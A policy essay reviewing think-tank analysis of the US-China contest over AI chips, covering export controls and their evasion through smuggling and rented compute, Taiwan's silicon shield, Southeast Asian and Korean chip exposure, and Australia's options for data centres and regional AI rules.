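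The article's evidence is that China's government has silenced and arrested critics of digital technology, uses AI to help censor, and barred executives from leaving the country after they sold their start-up, Manus, to Meta. People living under such a government have good reason to be careful with a pollster, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the 34-point difference is due to caution. The same survey found that people in emerging economies were generally more positive about AI than people in rich ones. This was also true in India, where critics are freer to speak, so repression is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

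The article is more persuasive about what has helped Chinese companies abroad. Low-cost models from DeepSeek and Z.ai are taking market share from American companies. The article attributes this to the models' open weights, which let anyone download and run a model for free. American enthusiasm would not offset that advantage. A ban on selling chips to China would not offset it either, because customers run the finished models on their own hardware.

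### Smuggled chips and rented chips

By late 2026 the argument at the Lowy Institute had moved to enforcement. *US-China*, an *Interpreter* article of 17 November, describes two ways to get around the export controls.

One way around the controls is smuggling, often through Southeast Asia. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. They allege the scheme sent about US$2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. In October Malaysian customs officers seized servers holding about US$12 million worth of AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's international airport.

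If the charges are right, US$2.5 billion would have bought 50,000 to 62,500 chips, assuming each costs US$40,000 to US$50,000 with its share of the server. In 2023, Edwards cited an estimate that China would need 30,000 Nvidia chips, of an older and weaker type, to commercialise a model like the one behind ChatGPT. This one alleged scheme could therefore have supplied a serious AI company, though hardly a national industry. Smuggling on this scale is also evidence that the controls are having an effect, since few buyers would pay a smuggler's premium and risk losing the shipment if Huawei could sell them something as good.

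Chinese companies can also get around the controls by using chips in other countries over the internet. INF Tech, a Chinese start-up, rented restricted chips from an Indonesian firm. *The New York Times* reported that Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's biggest foreign customers, had Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that appeared to serve China. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. Renting chips this way does not necessarily break the rules, because the original controls cover the sale and shipment of chips, and the rented chips stay outside China.

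Washington has responded with three measures, each aimed at a different gap:

- In May 2026 the Commerce Department moved to block sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. This stops a Chinese firm from buying chips for its own data centre in, say, Malaysia, but not from renting someone else's.
- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of restricted chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. The Senate had not voted on it by 17 November.
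- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location and detects tampering. A House committee passed it in March 2026.

The cloud bill would depend on data-centre owners knowing who their customers really are. Shell companies kept buying Intel processors for Chinese military supercomputers after 2015, which suggests that this is difficult. The Chip Security Act partly addresses smuggling, and resembles a recommendation in the 2024 *Interpreter* article to design chips whose hardware could enforce export controls.

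The Semiconductor Industry Association and others have resisted some of these measures. In August 2025, Nvidia argued that building back doors or remote "kill switches" into chips would give hackers a way in. The bill would require less than that, since a chip can report its location without letting anyone shut it down. The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Beijing had already summoned Nvidia over a tracking feature that the company said did not exist, and a law requiring one would give Chinese buyers, and perhaps others, a reason to consider other suppliers.

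### How far behind China was in late 2026

According to the November article, the main finding of the *Asia Power Snapshot*, a recent Institute paper on the two countries' contest over AI, is that the United States has a clear lead in frontier model capabilities. The paper attributes this lead to American dominance in compute. Five days later the Institute released its 2026 Asia Power Index. Shen (2026) writes in *China narrows US lead in Asia power index*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, that the Index report found Chinese AI models now rival American ones in quality.

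The Index scores aren't enough to determine which is right. The table combines the 2025 figures from *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report* (Patton and Sato, 2025) with the 2026 figures that Shen gives.

| Measure, with its 2025 weight | US 2025 | US 2026 | China 2025 | China 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 80.4 | 78.9 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| Economic capability (17.5%) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
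| Economic relationships (15%) | 56.8 | 58.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Diplomatic influence (10%) | 82.7 | 76.7 | 97.7 | 98.4 |

The American lead shrank from 6.7 points to 5.3, the smallest since the Index began in 2018, although China's own score slipped slightly. *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Ng, 2026) quotes the Institute's researchers, who blame "Washington's missteps" more than Chinese advances. The reasons *United States stumbles* (Marston and Sato, 2026) gives for the record fall in American diplomatic influence include the war with Iran and tariffs on trading partners, but not chips.

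Technology made up only 3.5 per cent of the total in the 2025 edition, and none of its indicators measured AI models or chip production. If the weights stayed the same in 2026, economic capability as a whole reduced the American lead by only about 0.2 points.

Direct comparisons of models are more useful. CIW reports that in March 2026 the best Chinese model was 2.7 per cent behind the best American one on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The top ratings are around 1,500, so a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American model roughly 56 per cent of the time. Many users would therefore barely notice the difference on an ordinary question.

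However, votes on short answers are a weak test of the long, difficult tasks on which frontier models now compete, so the two Lowy findings could both be true, but of different things. Chinese developers themselves accept that there is a gap. The Washington Post's *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices* (June 2026) reports that a product director at Z.ai compared the top American companies to sellers of Rolls-Royces and the top Chinese ones to sellers of Mercedes. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES reports that the United States launched 50 notable models in 2025 and China launched 30.

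The Snapshot's explanation, compute, is plausible, but American dominance in compute has causes besides export controls. Private investment in AI in 2025 was US$285.9 billion in the United States and US$12.4 billion in China, according to CIW, which cautions that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. With so much more investment, the United States would probably have more chips even if Nvidia could sell freely to everyone. The controls may also have reduced Chinese investment, since a data centre that can't get good processors is less worth financing. The investment totals don't separate out this effect.

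The best evidence that the controls themselves held China back is DeepSeek's failure with Huawei's chips and how far Chinese companies went to buy or rent Nvidia's. This evidence points to a real handicap, but a much smaller one than the freeze at 2022 levels that Allen described, since Chinese models came within 40 points of the Arena lead.

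## What the rivalry means for Taiwan, Southeast Asia and Australia

TSMC makes most of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have tried to smuggle or rent, and it makes the best of them in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for these chips helps to protect Taiwan. As explained in *Lithuania took on China*, a September 2026 article in the Lowy Institute's *Interpreter*, the theory is that a war would disrupt supply chains so badly that China has a reason not to start one, and other countries have a reason to defend Taiwan's de facto independence.

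### Taiwan's silicon shield

US export controls have weakened China's reason to hold back from attacking Taiwan. TSMC once earned nearly a fifth of its revenue from China, according to an older Lowy Institute article, but American rules halted much of that trade. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that the controls could be changing how much Taiwan's chips protect it. A war that stopped production would still cut China off from the older Taiwanese chips it can buy legally. But it would also deprive American AI companies of their main supplier, which Beijing might even count as a benefit, since their Chinese competitors already make do with much less.

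The American stake in Taiwan, by contrast, has grown. In *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy*, Storey (2026) reports that Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's AI servers, and that AI accounts for more than half of current US economic growth. President Trump has called Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip" in dealing with China. Storey thinks Taiwan looks more like a linchpin of American prosperity. Both could be right, since a president can bargain with something valuable. This dependence also gives Washington a reason to move production somewhere safer.

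That move is under way. TSMC's first big investment in America was US$12 billion. In July 2026 it announced another US$100 billion, bringing its total investment there to US$265 billion, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Storey expects TSMC to keep its most advanced production and its research in Taiwan, partly because the government fears losing the shield. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says most wafers made in America will still depend on Taiwanese processes, suppliers and know-how.

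American fabs are unlikely to replace Taiwan's soon, but they could still weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield". The United States would find it easier to stay out of a war over Taiwan if it had large fabs, even ones a generation behind the best, than if it had none. In November 2026 Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States needs Taiwan to win the AI contest. In a reply to Voice of America, the State Department praised Taiwan as a partner and welcomed TSMC's new American factories, which should eventually make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

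The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable, AI can make it unstoppable* warns that Washington could turn Taiwan's strength in chips against it through tariffs and demands for concessions. The article proposes an "AI shield", in which Taiwan would also make itself indispensable to AI infrastructure, research and governance. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost US$10 trillion, about a tenth of world output, and the shield would raise that cost. But a government willing to accept a US$10 trillion loss may not be deterred by a larger one.

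An AI shield would also tie Taiwan more closely to one industry. According to Storey, AI hardware already makes up about 80 per cent of Taiwan's exports, up from half before the pandemic, while exports other than chips and AI servers have fallen 40 per cent since 2022. If AI investment slumped, Taiwan would lose both income and some of its protection.

According to the September article on Lithuania, the shield's strength depends on Taiwan's dominance of the market, which in turn depends partly on foreign suppliers. Lithuanian companies specialise in lasers with ultrashort pulses, which can shape tiny structures without heating the material around them. Chipmakers increasingly need this precision as they stack chips for more computing power. Taiwan and Lithuania opened a joint laser research centre in 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed to expand it, with a focus on semiconductors.

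After Lithuania let Taipei open an office under the name "Taiwan" in 2021, Beijing retaliated by blocking or delaying Lithuanian exports. The Lowy Institute article presents Lithuania's laser trade with Taiwan as binding the two countries' futures together. That may be true, but Lithuania is too small to do much to defend Taiwan, and its lasers probably help more by helping TSMC stay ahead of other chipmakers.

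Taiwan has also tried to use its chip industry to win diplomatic concessions. In September 2025 it announced export controls on 47 chip-related products bound for South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there. It suspended the plan two days later, when Pretoria agreed to talk. In October 2026 it paused investment talks with Malaysia, whose prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had called Taiwan "part of China, period". The Lowy Institute's *Malaysia-Taiwan* explains that this leverage is limited because many Taiwanese wafers go to the Malaysian state of Penang for packaging and testing before export to the United States, so Taipei can't put much pressure on Malaysia without hurting its own companies.

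### Southeast Asia's two-sided exposure

Penang has done well by working with companies from many countries. Robert Walker, an economist at the Lowy Institute's Indo-Pacific Development Centre, calls Southeast Asia a connector economy, meaning it belongs to neither the American nor the Chinese bloc but links the supply chains of both. In his 2026 Analysis for the institute, *Between the superpowers*, he argues that this role is turning from an asset into a weakness.

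The region exported US$258 billion worth of chips in 2023, or 28 per cent of the world total. This overstates how much the region contributes to making those chips, because export figures count a chip's full price. When a factory in Penang packages a Taiwanese wafer, for example, Malaysia's exports include the wafer's whole value. Walker's figures for the main buyers are more useful for judging where the region is exposed.

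| Buyer, 2023 | Chips from Southeast Asia, US$ billion | Share of the region's chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Other Southeast Asian countries | 64 | 25% |
| China | 48 | 19% |
| Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | about 38 | 15% |
| United States | 19 | 7% |

Walker worries mainly about China's reaction to American export controls. The controls convinced Beijing that it could not safely depend on imported chips, so it expanded its effort to make its own, with government support that now exceeds US$150 billion in total. Chinese buyers then needed fewer foreign chips, and by 2024 China's imports of Southeast Asian chips had fallen almost 22 per cent from their 2021 peak. Allen estimates that Washington's 2022 ban covered only about one per cent of the world chip market, so Southeast Asia is losing sales mostly because of how China reacted to the ban.

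Walker concedes that the downturn after China's property market fell is partly responsible. He doubts that it explains the whole decline, which continued through China's recent export boom, even though the exported goods presumably contained chips too. This is reasonable evidence that weak demand at home was not the only cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of American controls. Beijing set up its state chip fund in 2014, years before the ban, so Chinese factories would have replaced some imports anyway. Measuring from a peak also makes the fall look larger, and dollar values mix changes in price with changes in quantity. Walker is probably right about the direction of the effect, but the 22 per cent figure doesn't show its size.

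The rivalry also brings investment. Companies that want to depend less on China, a strategy known as derisking, need somewhere else to package and test chips, and Southeast Asia already has the factories and skills. More than 90 per cent of foreign investment in the region's chip industry comes from the United States, Europe and the richer East Asian economies. China has supplied 1.8 per cent of investment in new projects since 2003. Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam attracted heavy investment in 2025, and Vietnam announced its first chip fabrication plant in 2026.

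Walker finds few alternatives to China as a customer for new factories. He wants Southeast Asian countries to trade more chips with one another. This would help, but many chips sold within the region go into products for customers elsewhere, so the region is a less independent market than it appears in the table.

Solar panels show the risk of the connector role. Chinese companies moved production to Southeast Asia to avoid US tariffs, and the region's exports of solar cells and panels reached almost US$20 billion in 2023, with more than three-quarters going to the United States. Washington began raising duties on them in June 2024, and by the end of 2025, American imports of these products from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had fallen by 85 per cent. Chips look safer, because similar duties would hurt American companies that have invested in the region. Even so, the United States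 has responded to smuggling by pressing governments there to tighten their own export controls.

Walker advises governments to put chips first, and electric vehicles and batteries second. Chip packaging adds little value, but he sees it as the first step towards more profitable work, as it was for China. He accepts temporary tariffs on imports of finished electric vehicles while local factories grow. He opposes subsidies for solar panels, which have lost their main market, and for critical minerals. Indonesia spent heavily to become the largest producer of refined nickel, but the industry damaged farming and the environment and brought the wider economy few benefits.

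Walker also wants members of ASEAN, the regional bloc, to stop bidding against one another. Multinational chip companies approach several governments to get the largest subsidy, which he calls "incentive shopping". Governments also duplicate training. Malaysia plans to train 60,000 engineers over a decade, while Vietnam wants to raise its skilled workforce from 7,000 to 50,000 by 2030. Walker proposes a shared training scheme, a body to coordinate investment and a framework for making the industry more transparent. ASEAN's existing plan includes similar ideas, but only as "non-binding principles".

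The diagnosis is convincing, but countries that are winning the bidding have little reason to stop. Vietnam, which is attracting new factories, would have to give up one of its ways of catching up with Malaysia. Governments could more easily agree to publish their offers than to limit them, and publishing them would still make it harder for a company to bluff about a rival bid.

### Thailand and South Korea

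Thailand has fallen behind in this competition. It exported just over US$10 billion worth of chips in 2024, about a tenth of Malaysia's total, and its chip exports have been mostly flat for more than a decade. In July 2026 its government launched the Siam Silica strategy, which aims by 2030 to establish one fab, two more advanced packaging plants and eight chip design companies, and to train just under 3,000 specialists. The Lowy Institute's *US restriction is chipping away ASEAN's semiconductor future* urges the region to expand beyond manufacturing, as Thailand would by establishing the design companies.

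The Lowy Institute's *Thailand’s semiconductor plan has a Washington problem* calls the plan's targets realistic but argues that Thailand should do more to enforce American export controls, as Malaysia has. The United States and its allies supply more than three-quarters of foreign investment in Thailand's chip industry, and they may hesitate to build in a country that lets restricted chips reach China. The cost to Thailand would depend on what Washington asks for. Thai factories could still sell ordinary chips to China if Thailand only had to inspect shipments of AI processors, but having to drop Chinese customers altogether would be far more expensive.

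South Korea's problem is that it depends on the AI boom. Samsung and SK Hynix together control more than 70 per cent of the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. According to the Lowy Institute's *South Korea rides the AI boom*, semiconductors made up nearly half of the country's exports in August 2026. The value of these semiconductor exports had tripled to almost US$47 billion, almost entirely because of higher prices. If chip prices halved and volumes stayed the same, South Korea's total exports would fall by almost a quarter.

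Few Koreans share directly in the gains, since less than 1 per cent of the workforce works in the chip sector. One concern in the article is that AI will draw money, talent and political attention away from industries that employ far more people. Even so, Samsung and SK Hynix have pledged US$520 billion for four new fabs, and the government's 2027 budget adds more than US$15 billion for chips and AI, mostly for the power and infrastructure that the fabs need. South Korea would therefore be exposed to a fall in AI spending even if the United States and China settled their differences.

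### What Australia could offer

Australia has no chip industry on this scale, so much of the Australian debate is about what else it could contribute. Marina Yue Zhang (2025), who works at the same research institute as Laurenceson, considered minerals in a 6 January article in the Lowy Institute's *The Interpreter*. She described a new "techno-nationalism" in which Washington restricts chips, Beijing restricts minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium, and both spend heavily to become self-reliant.

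Australia has large reserves of many critical minerals but relies on China to process them. Zhang thought that building a processing industry would take time, money and expertise, and that falling lithium prices had already put some plans in doubt. Closer ties with the United States might protect Australia's long-term interests, but both powers would scrutinise its choices. She advises Australia to diversify its partnerships. Like Laurenceson before her, she explains the dilemma more clearly than she explains what Australia should do when it can't satisfy both sides.

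Zhang also warns that American chipmakers could struggle to replace the Chinese market, which she says accounts for 65.6 per cent of global chip revenue. Much of that revenue presumably comes from chips that Chinese factories put into phones and computers for export. If those factories moved to Vietnam or India, they would still buy many of the same chips, so chipmakers would lose only part of their sales to China if the two economies split.

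The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published a more ambitious proposal about two weeks before the US chip ban. *Australia's semiconductor moonshot* (2022) called for Australia to make its own chips. It proposed A$1.5 billion in grants, subsidies and tax offsets to generate A$5 billion in manufacturing activity. Australia would start by spending A$400 million to help research laboratories develop pilot production lines. It would first make compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements and are useful in 5G equipment and electric vehicles, then build a commercial fab for older silicon chips, and move to leading-edge chips much later.

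ASPI's article justifies the plan partly by pointing to Taiwan's dominance of the most advanced chips. But the first Australian factories would make different chips, so a war over Taiwan would still cut off Australia's supply of AI processors. The article puts a commercial foundry at around A$2 billion, while the four Korean fabs would cost an average of US$130 billion each. ASPI expected sceptics to argue that Australia should design chips and leave manufacturing to others, and replied that this would leave the country totally reliant on foreign chips. That is a fair objection, but ASPI's plan would leave Australia almost as reliant for AI. The better argument for the plan is that compound semiconductors could be a worthwhile industry in their own right.

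Data centres are a more immediate option. The Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* reports that companies announced more than $100 billion of investment in Australian data centres between 2023 and 2025. Pax Silica is a US-led initiative, launched in December 2025, to build AI supply chains among trusted partners. The article argues that Australia should offer its partners computing infrastructure as well as minerals, before they divide up the work. It lists 15 members, but Voice of America reported 25 signatories by November 2026, so Australia has more competition for a leading role. ASPI's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* notes that Australia already belongs to more than 30 agreements on critical minerals, technology and economic security. Signing another will achieve little unless it is implemented.

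ASPI's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future* argues that AI companies with a substantial presence in Australia would pay more attention to its policies and be more willing to help its defence and intelligence agencies. They would certainly have more to lose from a dispute, but they must keep replacing their processors to stay competitive, and a company unhappy with Australian policy could install the next generation elsewhere. The processors would mostly be American designs made in Taiwan, so Washington would keep considerable control over what Australia could build.

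A Lowy Institute (2025) article on that year's federal budget proposes a publicly owned "AussieCloud" of data centres and AI supercomputing laboratories to reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. This would give Australia more control over its data, but the facilities would need the same imported chips. *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, treats dependence as something for Australia to manage. This approach seems more realistic for the most capable models, since a public cloud would not by itself give Australia a frontier model to run on it.

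Chinese AI gives Australia a choice of suppliers, each with different risks. In February 2025 the government banned DeepSeek's products from its systems and devices on national security grounds, as AAP's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI from government use* reported. ASPI's *As China’s AI industry grows, Australia must support its own* argues that bans come too late once Chinese technology is in cloud services, universities and hardware supply chains. A Lowy Institute article argues that Australians could build independent versions of DeepSeek's V3 model without sending data to China, because anyone can run it on their own computers. That would address the risk to data, but users would still have to check the model for political censorship and security flaws.

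### Setting AI rules with neighbours

Australia could also set conditions on AI companies that want to operate there. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*, from November 2026, says smaller democracies are gaining the leverage to do this. A year earlier, Ian Gribble warned in a Lowy Institute article that Australia was relying on old laws while other countries wrote new ones for AI.

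The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* (September 2026) recommends that countries write such rules together. The United States favours networks of trusted allies, while China promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organisation, and global summits have produced only non-binding statements. Regional groups are smaller and can attach rules to trade agreements, so a country that ignores the rules risks losing market access. Australia and Singapore already have a digital trade agreement with binding provisions on data flows, but it provides only for cooperation on AI. The article suggests making the AI provisions binding too, and copying the model in larger agreements such as the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific Rim countries and Britain.

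Trade access is a strong incentive, but ASEAN would find it hard to follow the article's main precedent, the European Union's AI Act. The EU has a parliament and courts that can bind its members, whereas ASEAN works by consensus, and Walker criticised its chip plan because the principles were non-binding. ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which is to include provisions on AI, will be a better test because it has treaty status.

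The article argues that imperfect binding rules are better than none, though it acknowledges that different rules in different regions could make compliance harder for AI developers. The case for binding rules is easiest to defend where neighbouring countries already agree on the harm. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each banned the chatbot Grok over its use to make deepfakes, so a common rule on deepfakes looks more achievable than a general Southeast Asian law on AI.
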